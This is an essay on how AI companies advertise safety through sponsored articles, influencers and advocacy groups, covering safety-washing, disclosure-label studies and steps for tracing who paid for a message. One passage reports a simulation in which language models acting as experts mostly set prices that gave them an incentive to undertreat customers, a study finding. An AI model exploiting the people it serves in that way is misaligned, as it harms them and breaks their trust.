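# AI companies' safety claims in paid media and how much to discount them

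## What paid safety claims are and why they are hard to judge

AI companies pay for advertisements, articles and influencer posts, some of which claim that a product, or the company behind it, is safe. A typical example, released on a newswire on 8 April 2026, looks like a short consumer article about teenagers and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In it, Meaghan B. Murphy, a "ChatGPT power user and mom", gives tips to parents. The fourth paragraph begins "Safety is a key part of the experience", and a list of protections for teenagers follows. Readers learn only in the closing lines that a publicity firm, D S Simon Media (2026), produced the piece "on behalf of OpenAI".

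A parent can easily miss those lines. Even one who reads them still has to decide how much to trust the sentence about safety, and a few months of using ChatGPT will hardly help with that.

Companies make such claims because reassuring customers helps sell products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that putting safety first gave corporate buyers confidence that Anthropic's models carry less risk than competitors' models (Gioino, 2026, *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*).

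### Who controls the wording

A display advertisement, which here includes television commercials, fills a space or time slot separate from the surrounding articles or programmes. An agency usually writes it, and the company approves every word. Anthropic's commercial of July 2026, which aired during a World Cup quarter-final, is unusual because it asserts so little. In *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, Landymore (2026) describes a burning house, then software scanning the faces in a crowd while a voice asks "Can AI be trusted?", then a cemetery. Creative Moment's *Anthropic asks the hard questions, but has it built your trust?* describes the film, made by the agency Mother, as a collage of questions more than answers. Although a question can't be false, the film still carries a safety message, which Landymore took to be that Anthropic's people are the good guys of the industry.

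Gioino thinks such advertising backfires, and cites the airlines as a precedent. By the 1930s they were keeping mountains, night flying and maintenance work out of their advertisements. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s with a campaign about its security, and in December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. According to the aviation security expert Glen Winn, the whole industry stopped using the word "safe" because of the bombing. The parallel is suggestive, but Gioino has no survey of what viewers took from Anthropic's film.

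Sponsored content, or native advertising, is paid material made to look like the articles or posts around it. The company or a firm it hires writes or approves the text, and the outlet contributes its layout and some of its credibility. The April article is similar in that a hired firm wrote it as a consumer story and sent it out for websites to run beside their own. In a companion piece, *OpenAI and Meaghan B Murphy Discuss How ChatGPT Can Make Everyday Life*, the firm, D S Simon Media, described the accompanying media tour as "conducted by OpenAI". Nothing in the April text indicates whether OpenAI paid Murphy.

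A company and the influencer it pays share control over a post, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each has. The best-documented safety campaign of this kind is for Instagram, not a chatbot. Meta has sponsored hundreds of family influencers, along with doctors and psychologists, to promote its safety features for teenagers, according to research by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that Duffy reports in *Meta’s campaign to promote scrutinized youth safety features*. One influencer told parents that Instagram's Teen Accounts were "providing maximum protection". Meta said it had not mandated the details of that post. Even if that is true, Meta chose whom to pay and invited influencers to events where they met executives and collected information about the features, so it could influence what they said without writing their posts.

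AI companies also use influencers. Straight Arrow's *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’* covers a summer-camp-themed trip to the Hudson Valley, where OpenAI took a group of influencers to try out and promote a new work tool. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) identifies more than 80 influencers on X who likely took money to endorse articles and mostly did not disclose it. Most of the articles favoured the AI industry, and some attacked "AI doomers", people who warn of catastrophe from AI. Those attacks are a kind of safety claim, since they imply that the danger is overblown.

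Advocacy advertisements promote a policy or a candidate. The donor's name is often hard to see because a separate group writes and places the message. AI companies and a few of their executives and investors gave over $180 million to such groups ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the advertising this money buys has no visible connection to AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) quotes one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Some advocacy does address safety. Several people involved in California's Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition did not know that OpenAI was funding it, according to San Francisco Standard reporting cited in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing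 Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Futurism's *Open Secrets* adds that lawyers working for OpenAI founded the group.

A company's own publications (blog posts, safety reports, help pages) matter here because the advertising leads to them, although they are not strictly paid media, since no outlet takes a fee. The April article, for instance, ends by sending parents to a ChatGPT page. The company fully controls the wording of these publications, and the reader knows it. For example, in *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the announcement accompanying the commercial, Anthropic describes a survey of 52,000 Americans, credits its own Long-Term Benefit Trust with "impartial oversight", and promises to report publicly on what it does about people's concerns.

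### Persuasion knowledge

In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people know about attempts to persuade them. People build this knowledge over years of dealing with advertisements and salespeople, and use it to decide how to respond. Two parts of it are relevant to paid safety claims: recognising that a message is an advertisement, and understanding what the advertiser wants from its audience.

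People can recognize that a post is paid for without understanding how it serves the sponsor. Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, told Duffy that people have learned to notice when an influencer is paid to promote diet pills. Paul doubts that they are as alert when the product is "a sense of safety". A parent may see the tag #MetaPartner, realize that the post is paid for, and still take it for a public service announcement. D S Simon Media wrote near the end of the April article that the focus for families is "less about limiting access and more about understanding the tools". That may be sound advice, but it also suits a company with teenage users, and a reader who notices only the helpful tone will miss this.

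Persuasion knowledge is narrower than general distrust. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, Amodei wrote that ordinary people suspect companies like Anthropic of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". Someone who suspects the AI industry of this can still read the April article as journalism and not apply that suspicion to it. Experiments with labels can test how much people discount a message once they recognise it as persuasion.

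### Why using a product does not reveal whether it is safe

A parent knows what ChatGPT costs before signing up and finds out within a week or two whether it helps with homework. But safety is largely what economists call a credence quality, meaning that buyers cannot judge it even after using the product, because the failures that matter are rare.

Users can learn little about a chatbot's safety from their own experience. Suppose one chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, another does so once in 100,000, and each user has 300 conversations a year. About 97% of the worse chatbot's users will get through the year without a dangerous answer, compared with 99.7% of the better one's, so nearly all users have the same experience even though one chatbot is ten times as dangerous. But across a million such users, the worse chatbot would give about 30,000 dangerous answers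 a year, and a company that looks for them will find plenty.

Some failures are invisible even when they happen. ChatGPT can notify parents when a teenager's conversation turns to suicide or self-harm. When Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested the feature, the alerts frequently arrived more than 24 hours later. A parent whose phone stays silent cannot tell a quiet evening from a late alert. OpenAI later brought out a separate product, ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* lists among its open questions how well the guardrails work in practice, and in October 2026 the organisation found that they were not working as promised, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported. It took deliberate testing to learn this. (The tester is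 no stranger to the company, either: in January Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI had announced joint support for a California ballot measure on children and AI.)

Some safety features are easy to check. The April article mentions "quiet hours", which a parent can set and test the same evening. It also mentions limits on exposure to "extreme beauty ideals", which a parent can't verify from a settings page. Both claims appear in the same paragraph, and the one parents can check may well make the other seem more credible.

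Economists call a market where buyers can't judge quality a "market for lemons", after the American word for a bad used car. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad, sellers of good ones can't get a fair price. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) presents a user study built on this idea, in which people choose among AI systems of uncertain quality. It suggests that even a simple badge can reduce harmful choices if it reliably flags the bad systems. Quality in that study meant accuracy, which outsiders can measure. Safety is harder to judge, because the owner of a bad car finds out when it breaks down, while the buyer of an unsafe AI system may not find out at all.

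*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes simulated markets in which customers cannot tell whether an expert has supplied the treatment they needed. In one version, with language models playing both roles, the experts mostly set prices that openly gave them an incentive to undertreat. The customers put the chance of undertreatment at 50%, and none ever consulted an expert. Simulated customers are weak evidence about real parents, but the logic carries over to safety claims. When nobody can check them, truthful claims and empty ones look alike, and distrust hurts honest companies too.

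### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means making a product look safer, or safety look like a higher priority for the company, than the evidence warrants. A company can do this without lying. It can pick and publicise whichever approach to safety is most convenient, talk about "safety" when it means that its chatbot avoids bias and insults, or show journalists a safety team that has little power. Buyers who believe the message take fewer precautions, and a company that has already won their trust through publicity has less reason to spend money on actual safety.

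A serious objection to the term "safety-washing" is that experts disagree about what real AI safety work is, whereas an outsider can measure a factory's carbon emissions or inspect how a farm keeps its hens. For example, a company may call its work on bias "safety". Some researchers think this work diverts attention from the danger that advanced AI could escape human control. Others find the arguments for that danger weak and think a safety team should reduce present harms. Someone in the second group who advertises work on bias as safety is being sincere, and accusing them of safety-washing attacks them for holding a different theory.

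One can reply that the right standards for climate policy and animal welfare are not settled either, and that it matters whether a team works on bias because it believes in the work or because the harder problem looked too difficult. But motives are hard to prove from outside, which limits this reply.

The objection is strongest against accusations that a whole company is safety-washing. Whether Anthropic or OpenAI "takes safety seriously" depends on what one thinks the main danger is, so a critic who makes that accusation needs to explain what they think safety requires. The objection is a much weaker defense of a specific claim about a product. For example, a self-harm alert that arrives a day late is a bad alert whatever one thinks about the long-run future of AI.

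### Two neighbouring terms

AI washing is a different practice, in which companies exaggerate how much AI a product contains or what the AI can do. Regulators coined the term by analogy with greenwashing, according to *AI Washing* (Fernandes, Glonina and colleagues, 2026), which gives the example of Nate, a shopping app. In April 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission filed a complaint alleging that Nate's former chief executive had sought investment for an app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases, while contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere entered the orders by hand. *AI-washing* (2025) extends the term to companies that play down their use of AI. In both cases, the misleading claim is about the technology and may have nothing to do with whether anyone gets hurt.

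Advertising can avoid AI washing and still carry an unsupported safety message. Katten's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* summarises a case in which the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, examined a baby monitor labelled "AI-Powered". The monitor had an AI chip, so the label had support. In the maker's internal tests, however, the monitor was about 78% accurate at detecting crying, and it worked only at certain distances and with the infant in frame. NAD concluded that the detection claims could convey an assurance of safety that the maker had not substantiated. Such assurances can be worded very softly. Advertising Week quotes monitor advertising that told parents they could "rest easy".

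Greenwashing is the oldest of these ideas and has by far the largest literature. Montgomery, Lyon and Barg (2023), in *No End in Sight?*, define it as communication that misleads people into overly positive beliefs about an organisation's environmental performance, practices or products. The definition depends on what the audience comes to believe, so a critic can apply it without proving intent. It also works for safety claims if "environmental" is replaced with "safety". The techniques carry over too. A common one is to disclose the good news and leave out the bad, which *Greenwashing and Green Marketing on Social Media* treats as the core of greenwashing. Montgomery and colleagues add "futurewashing", unsupported promises about what a company will do later, with net-zero pledges as the main example. AI companies also make promises about future conduct, and a reader cannot check those against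 present performance.

Greenwashing research is no basis for estimating how often AI companies' safety claims mislead, because its figures for green claims vary widely even though the underlying facts are relatively easy to measure. *Green Trust as a Mediator* cites an analysis of magazines from the early 1990s in which 58% of green advertisements contained at least one misleading claim, but also later studies in which most green claims were truthful. Readers may also respond differently to safety claims, since a parent who believes a false one puts a child at risk, whereas a shopper misled by a green label on a detergent suffers little personally. That risk could make the parent warier or more eager for reassurance.

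Paid safety claims also lack a common unit. Montgomery and colleagues report that the non-profit InfluenceMap found that 70% of funds marketed on environmental and social criteria failed to meet their targets. InfluenceMap could count these failures because the funds had targets. Anthropic has promised to report the "specific actions" it takes on the public's hard questions, but the promise includes no figure or deadline.

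## Finding out whether a message was paid for

Readers who don't realise that a company paid for an article have no reason to discount it. Most readers don't realise this, even when the article carries a disclosure label (words or a symbol indicating that someone paid). Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition*, showed 800 US adults a web page with an article about mobile banking. Most were given a version with a label marking the article as sponsored content, and only 9% of that group recognised it as advertising.

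### How readers miss the label

The article was real sponsored content from Bank of America. Amazeen and Wojdynski randomly varied the label's wording, its visual prominence and whether the bank's logo appeared beside it. They also varied the publisher, showing the article in the page design of either Vox, an online-only outlet, or an established newspaper (The New York Times for liberals, The Wall Street Journal for conservatives). After reading the article and doing an unrelated task, participants said whether the page had contained any advertising and, if so, where. They counted anyone who mentioned the article, or the page as a whole, as having recognised the advertising.

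| Feature of the label | Version | Readers who recognised the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| | "Paid advertisement from" the bank | 12.0% |
| Prominence | Small, light grey text | 5.5% |
| | Large text on a red box | 11.0% |
| Sponsor's logo | Absent | 6.6% |
| | Present | 10.5% |

The wording of the disclosure had the largest effect, but even with the plainest wording, 88% of readers didn't recognise the advertisement. The logo's effect was statistically uncertain until Amazeen and Wojdynski adjusted for differences between readers, such as age and education. Younger and better-educated people recognised the advertisement more often.

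The 9% figure may be somewhat low. About half of the participants said they had seen advertising somewhere on the page, and some who understood that the bank had paid for the article may have taken "advertising" to mean banners. But earlier experiments that Amazeen and Wojdynski review often found recognition rates below 20%.

Wojdynski had already tested label design on 343 people in *The Deceptiveness of sponsored news articles*. Prominent labels and logos also made people in that experiment more likely to recognize the article as advertising, but the logo led more of them to mistake the label for a separate display advertisement, which leaves the article looking like journalism. Clearer wording made no detectable difference. However, Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans found that labels containing "advertising" or "sponsored" worked better than other wordings. Labels above the headline worked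 less well than those placed just after the start of the text or well into it, so a reader who checks only the top of a page is looking where labels are least effective.

The weakest wording in the table resembles the "partner" wording that influencers tend to use, which could also describe an unpaid collaboration. In November 2026, Everything-PR News' *Influencer Disclosures* (2026) examined 53 creator posts and found "partner" wording in 26 of the 39 Instagram captions, against #ad in seven. The sample is small and comes from a public relations trade site, and a tag on Instagram may work differently from a label on a news page. Still, Meta's #MetaPartner and the tag OpenAI's influencers use, #chatgpt_partner, both follow this pattern.

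None of these experiments used an article about AI. A parent worried about a chatbot might read more carefully than someone skimming a piece on mobile banking, but the experiments didn't test that. Such a parent would have found less to notice in the closing lines of the April article about ChatGPT than in any label in the table.

### What recognition does to the publisher

Participants who recognised the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility lower, at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 among those who did not recognise it and 4.39 among those who saw an ordinary article with a banner. Established newspapers fared no better than Vox, but many participants could not remember which outlet they had been reading, so this comparison is weak.

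Amazeen and Wojdynski assigned the labels at random, but they could not control who recognised the advertisement, and only about 65 people did. Those people may have been more critical of publishers to begin with. They also felt warmer towards journalism in general, scoring it 60 out of 100, against 51 for those who did not recognise the advertisement. Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that people who can spot imitation journalism appreciate real journalism more, but it could equally be that people who value journalism read more attentively.

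If the damage comes from recognition, publishers have a reason to keep labels faint, and Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence that some publishers toned theirs down after advertisers complained. But a fuller label might reduce the damage. In *Moving towards transparency for native advertisements on news websites*, Krouwer, Poels and Paulussen (2019) told all 453 participants that they had seen an advertisement, then asked how credible they found the advertiser and news media. Labels that explained who wrote the piece or why the outlet needs advertising revenue made the arrangement seem more transparent than "partner content" or "sponsored by" did, and that perceived transparency raised credibility. The next section covers how labels change belief in the advertised claim itself.

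### How labels disappear in sharing

When someone posts a link on a social network, the network typically builds a preview from the headline, a picture and the outlet's name. The sponsorship label is part of the page, so the preview can easily omit it. Amazeen and Vargo studied sponsored articles shared on Twitter in 2021. *Content Confusion* (Amazeen, 2024) summarises their finding that disclosures often disappear when articles move from news sites to social media.

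A sponsored article can lose its label when someone shares it. Force, a marketing executive at Meltwater, which sells media-monitoring software, wrote *Influencer marketing has an AI trust problem* (2026), an article about honesty in influencer marketing, for the trade site Social Media Today. The site classifies the article as sponsored, and the page's address contains "spons", but the title, description and site name that the page supplies for previews don't mention sponsorship. Someone who finds the article through a colleague's post may see the colleague's recommendation and the outlet's name without a sponsorship label.

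### Tracing posts that never had a label

An outsider can find evidence that unlabelled posts belong to a campaign. In Model Republic's November 2026 investigation, Philip Dowdell identified at least two dozen AI-related campaigns, each built around one web page that influencers on X promoted. He attributes them to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm.

The evidence came from the links influencers posted, which were typically shortened links that sent readers through a tracking site to the promoted article almost instantly. The tracking address included a code for the influencer and the campaign. Click tracking is routine online, but here an intermediary did it, and the same intermediary appeared behind more than 8,000 posts, most of them unrelated to AI.

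Model Republic ties that tracking site to Urban Legend in two ways. Links that WIRED magazine identified as the firm's in 2022 ran through the same site. Many of the newer links also end at addresses that name a source for the visit, and all of those include "urban_legend". An archived copy of the firm's software from December 2023 contains terms under which creators "will be paid fees for Conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups.

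This is strong evidence that the posts used Urban Legend's system. Model Republic infers that each influencer was paid for each post, and marks this as an inference with "likely" and "appears". The inference could be wrong for some posts, because a post that nobody clicked might earn nothing under a pay-per-click contract, and somebody could copy another person's link.

The evidence about who the clients were is even weaker. One post carried an advertisement label and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Several campaigns promoted Nvidia's interests, but Nvidia could have benefited without paying for them. Many others attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", so the AI industry should not be treated as a single client. Urban Legend declined to comment.

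Model Republic has an interest in the subject because its publisher, The Midas Project, campaigns on the conduct of AI companies. That is a reason to check its work, and readers can do so because it publishes the underlying data. It also reports that three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety line. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, a New York Times report (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026), mentions another campaign on that side, which paid ordinary people to call for tighter AI regulation.

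OpenAI's own influencer campaign is easier to see because many of its posts carry a tag. 24matins' *OpenAI mise sur les influenceurs pour promouvoir ChatGPT* (2026) cites figures that the analytics firm HypeAuditor gave Business Insider: 61 Instagram posts with a ChatGPT partner tag in June 2026, 122 in July and 141 in August. One back-to-school campaign showed a parent using ChatGPT to help with maths and highlighted its safety tools for teenagers. The figures cover only tagged posts, so they can't show how many paid posts lack a tag.

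Payment in kind is harder to classify. One guest at OpenAI's August retreat captioned her pictures "got to go to summer camp with @openai @chatgpt" (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead*). An attentive follower would guess that OpenAI was the host, but couldn't tell from the caption who covered the cost, which one commentator estimated at $10,000 per guest.

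Some political influencers say they would hide a payment. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, invented a political consultancy and emailed 60 US political influencers. It offered them $750 to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate, on condition that they did not disclose the payment. Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026) reports that 21 expressed interest without objecting to the condition, five refused and two asked questions about it. NewsGuard then held 12 phone calls, in which nine influencers or their representatives confirmed that they would hide the payment. None of the influencers was paid or made a video.

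The full title of NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) overstates this result by putting the share who "agree" at 35%. That figure counts all 21 who showed interest. Nine of those contacted, or 15%, confirmed, and one talent manager later disputed that the talks amounted to accepting an agreement.

Neither percentage is a good estimate for posts about AI safety. NewsGuard matched each offer to the influencer's politics, so it was asking people to promote views they probably shared. Disclosure rules also differ. An organisation that pays political influencers told CNN (2024) that no law required the influencers to disclose the payments, whereas the US Federal Trade Commission expects disclosure when a creator promotes a product. An influencer who would hide money from a political campaign might be more willing to disclose money from OpenAI. The test does show that some influencers will agree to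 secrecy when a client asks for it, and their followers would then see no label.

### A procedure for tracing payment

It helps to save a copy of the page or post before starting, because it may change once people know someone is asking. The steps are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest, and a clear answer at any point makes some of the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Look for a label.** Read the whole page, including the closing lines, and expand the full caption of a social media post. Treat "partner", "presented by" and "in association with" as likely signs of payment. If the article arrived through a shared link, open the original page. This step misses undisclosed payments, and a label such as "sponsored by" still leaves open whether the company or the outlet wrote the text.

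2. **Check the byline.** Search for the author's name and employer. Force's job title, for example, shows that a vendor's executive wrote the article on influencer marketing. The April article about ChatGPT has no reporter's byline, but its dateline names GlobeNewswire, a service that distributes press releases. A respectable outlet is no guarantee that the author is real. Rijo (2026), in *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist*, reports that Forbes, Entrepreneur and CIO had run such writers' bylines. A byline check also misses a real author who took money privately.

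3. **Find the site section.** Look at the page's address and at the category in which the site files it. Of the five Trending Politics articles in the campaigns that Model Republic traced, the site had filed four as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Not every outlet marks sponsored pieces in their addresses, as Amazeen points out, so an ordinary-looking address proves little. Check as well that the site is what it seems: Waugh (2026), in *Fake Forbes websites and the PR agency offering guaranteed coverage*, found imitation Forbes sites full of promotional content.

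4. **Follow the link redirects.** Paste a shortened link into a tool that lists every address it passes through, and look for an intermediary or a tag naming a marketing firm. Then see whether other accounts use the same intermediary. A single tracked link means little, since ordinary newsletters and shops use them too. The method fails when a post has no link or when the client pays a flat fee and doesn't track clicks. In that case, compare the wording of several posts. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026), in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, mention creators who posted oddly similar messages supporting a Senate hopeful in Kentucky. Similar wording suggests coordination, though unpaid supporters can share a script as well.

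5. **Search the advertisement libraries.** These are public databases in which some platforms list the advertisements they have sold, often with the advertiser's name. They are useful when a company pays to show a post to more people. If it pays the influencer directly, the platform may sell no advertisement and have nothing to list. The Mozilla Foundation found in 2021 that TikTok had no such tools at all, and that it did not effectively enforce its own rule on disclosing paid partnerships.

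6. **Identify the funder.** If a group published or promoted the message, look for its donors, founders and parent organisation in its filings and press coverage. Do this for critics of AI companies too. Some groups need not name their donors, and even insiders may not know them, as with the child-safety coalition that OpenAI funded. A donor who supports a group in general may also have had nothing to do with the particular message.

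7. **Ask the author directly.** A useful question covers more than cash: "Did anyone give you money, travel, products or access in connection with this, and did they see it before you published?" Put the same question to the company. People can lie or ignore the question, and none of the sites that Model Republic asked about its findings replied. They can also remove the evidence. The Daily Wire's *your favorite internet personalities may be bought and paid for by politicians* retells a New York Times finding that a candidate for governor of California paid a TikTok creator $25,000 for one post, which someone deleted after the newspaper contacted the creator's agency. When TechCrunch asked a guest at OpenAI's retreat about the trip, she appears to have taken down one video and kept others that don't directly mention it, according to a Ukrainian version of the report by Сизов (2026), in *Блогерів,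 що взяли участь в PR заході OpenAI, розкритикували їхні підписники*.

If all seven steps turn up nothing, the message may or may not have been paid for. A buyer can judge the safety claim as though the company had made it, which does little harm if that assumption is wrong. A journalist who wants to call someone a paid promoter needs evidence of payment. In November 2026 a spreadsheet circulated online as a leaked list of influencers on the Democratic National Committee's payroll. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found no evidence that the committee had paid any of them, and the document appeared to be an ordinary roster of creators.

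Proof of payment doesn't show whether the person believes the message either. The same Daily Wire article describes a creator named Greene, who criticised Tom Steyer, another candidate for governor, in February. Steyer's campaign paid Greene $21,500 in May, and Greene then called Steyer the strongest progressive in the race. Greene told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he takes money only from campaigns he would support anyway, and that he had come to see Steyer as the most viable candidate. Outsiders can't tell whether the payment caused the reversal. A careful report would give the amount and both dates, and quote Greene's explanation.

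## How far readers discount a message they know is an advertisement

Readers who see a disclosure label usually trust the message only a little less. The best evidence is *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020), which pools the results of earlier experiments. It covers 473 results from 61 papers, based on 57 separate data sets and about 279,000 participants. Each result compares people who saw sponsored content with a label to people who saw it without one. The content ranged from brand placements in films to newspaper advertorials and blog posts.

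### The average effect of a label

Eisend and colleagues express each effect as a correlation, r, between seeing a label and the rating a person gave. It runs from −1 to 1. Zero means the label made no difference, and a negative number means it lowered the rating. Correlations are hard to picture, so the table below also gives each effect in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the ratings are. Typically, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. For two groups of equal size, the effect in standard deviations is d = 2r / √(1 − r²).

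| What the label changed | r | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | +.255 | +0.53 |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | +.257 | +0.53 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | +.110 | +0.22 |
| Credibility of the message or its source | −.132 | −0.27 |
| Attitude to the brand | −.108 | −0.22 |
| Attitude to the advertisement | −.060 | −0.12 (could be chance) |
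| Intention to buy, or to act in the brand's favour | −.023 | −0.05 (could be chance) |

Credibility fell by 0.27 standard deviations, about half as much as recognition rose. The average reader who saw a label found the content about as credible as someone at the 39th percentile of readers who saw none. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the drop is about a third of a point. Intention to buy hardly changed, and that estimate comes from by far the most people, about 137,600.

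Parents and journalists care about how much less people believe a particular claim because of who paid for it, and none of these measures quite matches that. Credibility includes ratings of the source as well as the message. Attitude to the advertisement combines acceptance of the advertiser's claims with general liking for the advertisement, and its average fall was too small to tell apart from zero.

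The results for credibility also varied around their average far more than chance would produce. Selective publication is probably not the main explanation for the effect, because unpublished papers gave results similar to published ones. By a crude check, it would also take 4,404 missing null results to make the fall in credibility statistically insignificant.

These figures include people who overlooked the label, but the discount was only slightly larger in samples where everyone was aware of it. In those samples, which supplied seven of the credibility results, r was −.161, or about a third of a standard deviation. It was −.127 in the other samples, and the difference could easily be chance. Recognition rose about twice as much in the aware samples as in the others. So inattention doesn't seem to explain why the discount is so small, although it does explain why so few readers recognise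 advertisements.

### Recognising an advertisement and understanding it

The two parts of persuasion knowledge have different effects. Eisend and colleagues separated them with a path model, a set of equations that estimates how much of a label's effect follows each possible route. Each step in a route has a coefficient, which is the number of standard deviations by which one variable changes when the variable before it rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. Multiplying the coefficients along a route gives that route's contribution.

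A label raises recognition by .255, and recognition raises understanding of persuasive intent by .294. The label also raises understanding directly, by .182, so its total effect on understanding is .182 + (.255 × .294), or .257. Understanding then lowers attitude to the brand by .326, partly directly and partly because people who understand the intent resist the message more and find it less credible. Multiplying .257 by −.326 gives −.084, close to the model's figure of −.077 for the label's total effect on brand attitude.

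Recognizing that a message is an ad has no clear overall effect on attitude (−.023). It mainly helps people remember the brand. Recognition should lower attitude by about .10 by leading people to understand the ad, so its other effects must raise attitude by about .07 to leave a total that small. Most of this increase comes from memory, since people who remember a brand tend to like it a little more. The coefficients therefore imply that recognition without understanding slightly benefits the sponsor.

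By these estimates, a parent who knows that a #MetaPartner post is paid for will discount it very little unless they also think about why Meta wants families to feel reassured.

The model's estimates are less reliable than their three decimal places suggest. Experimenters randomly assign the labels but not readers' understanding of them. Someone who already dislikes a brand may be quicker to see a sales motive, in which case the dislike causes the understanding. Some of the links also rest on very little data. The correlations of understanding with credibility and with recognition come from four results each.

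A label can also help the sponsor by making it look honest. *Disclosure-Driven Recognition of Native Advertising* (2023) reports an experiment in which 133 people read a blog post. The disclosure helped readers recognize the post as advertising, which lowered their opinion of the brand and their interest in buying. It also made the post seem more transparent, which raised both. The sample is small, so the estimate of each effect is rough, but the pattern fits the finding by Krouwer and colleagues that fuller labels raised credibility by making the arrangement look open. If both effects usually occur together, they would partly cancel, and the average effect should be small.

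### When the label appears and how it is worded

The effect on credibility depends heavily on the circumstances. The table shows the conditions under which Eisend and colleagues found clear differences.

| Condition | r for credibility | r otherwise | Results compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label appears after the content | −.423 | −.014 | 15 and 67 |
| Label appears during the content | .003 | −.330 | 39 and 43 |
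| Label includes the word "advertising" | .008 | −.150 | 6 and 76 |
| High-involvement product, one people choose with care | −.036 | −.301 | 52 and 14 |
| Participants in the United States | −.232 | −.031 | 50 and 32 |

A label that comes after the content lowers credibility by more than 0.9 standard deviations, over three times the average effect. Late labels raised understanding about as much as other labels did (.278 versus .254), which doesn't fit Eisend and colleagues' prediction that late labels would do more damage by making people think harder about the advertiser's intent. A likelier explanation is that readers who have already taken a piece as genuine feel deceived when they learn who paid for it.

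The April article about ChatGPT has this kind of disclosure in its closing lines. A parent who reads that far might discount the article heavily. Most of the benefit to OpenAI would then come from parents who stop earlier, which is easy to do on a web page.

Labels that appear during the content had no average effect on credibility. Readers are also more likely to notice labels there than above the headline, so the placement that informs readers best may also hurt the advertiser's credibility least. Advertisers who keep their labels faint evidently don't expect this.

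Labels with the word "advertising" raised recognition about twice as much as labels without it (.418 against .204), and credibility did not fall. The credibility figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six results, which may have little in common with the other 76. If the finding holds, companies can use the word without losing trust, whether or not their claims deserve it.

If understanding drives the discount, a label that mentions the intent to persuade should increase it. Such labels raised understanding far more than other labels (.449 against .203). They also lowered brand attitude more (−.171 against −.094), but this difference could be due to chance, and they lowered credibility by, if anything, less. The evidence on label wording therefore only partly supports the path model.

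The reader's age matters when companies advertise a product as safe for teenagers. Labels clearly raised recognition among adults (.300) but hardly at all among children and adolescents (.019). Adults liked the brand less when they saw a label, while younger people liked it slightly more. Only eight of the results on brand attitude come from minors, so that slight rise may not be a real effect. Even so, a teenager who sees a ChatGPT partner tag may not discount the post as an adult would.

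Readers discounted advertisements less for products that they choose with care, where the stakes are higher. Credibility fell by less than a tenth of a standard deviation for these high-involvement products and by more than six-tenths for low-involvement ones. Buyers who care about a product may pay more attention to an advertisement's content than to its source, or they may have been suspicious before they saw any label. A chatbot for one's child is presumably a high-involvement product, although a free app that takes a minute to install could be a low-involvement one.

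Eisend and colleagues tested each condition separately, so the apparent effect of one may be due to another. For instance, if the experiments with late labels also used cheap snacks, the two effects would be hard to tell apart. The figures may also be dated. The fall in brand attitude shrank by .044 with each later year of data collection, and at that pace an average fall of .108 would disappear in two and a half years. Credibility showed no clear trend.

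### A label and a forewarning on the same advertisement

The closest test of a claim about corporate responsibility uses an oil company's advertisement. In 2018, as part of a $5 million campaign, ExxonMobil paid for an article called "The Future of Energy" on the website of The New York Times. The newspaper's advertising studio produced it. The article described ExxonMobil's work on making fuel from algae and said the company would be able to produce 10,000 barrels a day by 2025. That would have been 0.2% of the company's refinery capacity, according to Boston University's *Native Ads Are Shaping Climate Opinions*. The article left out the company's plans for producing fossil fuels, and in 2023 ExxonMobil announced that it was ending its investment in algae.

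An AI company could advertise a minor safety project in the same way.

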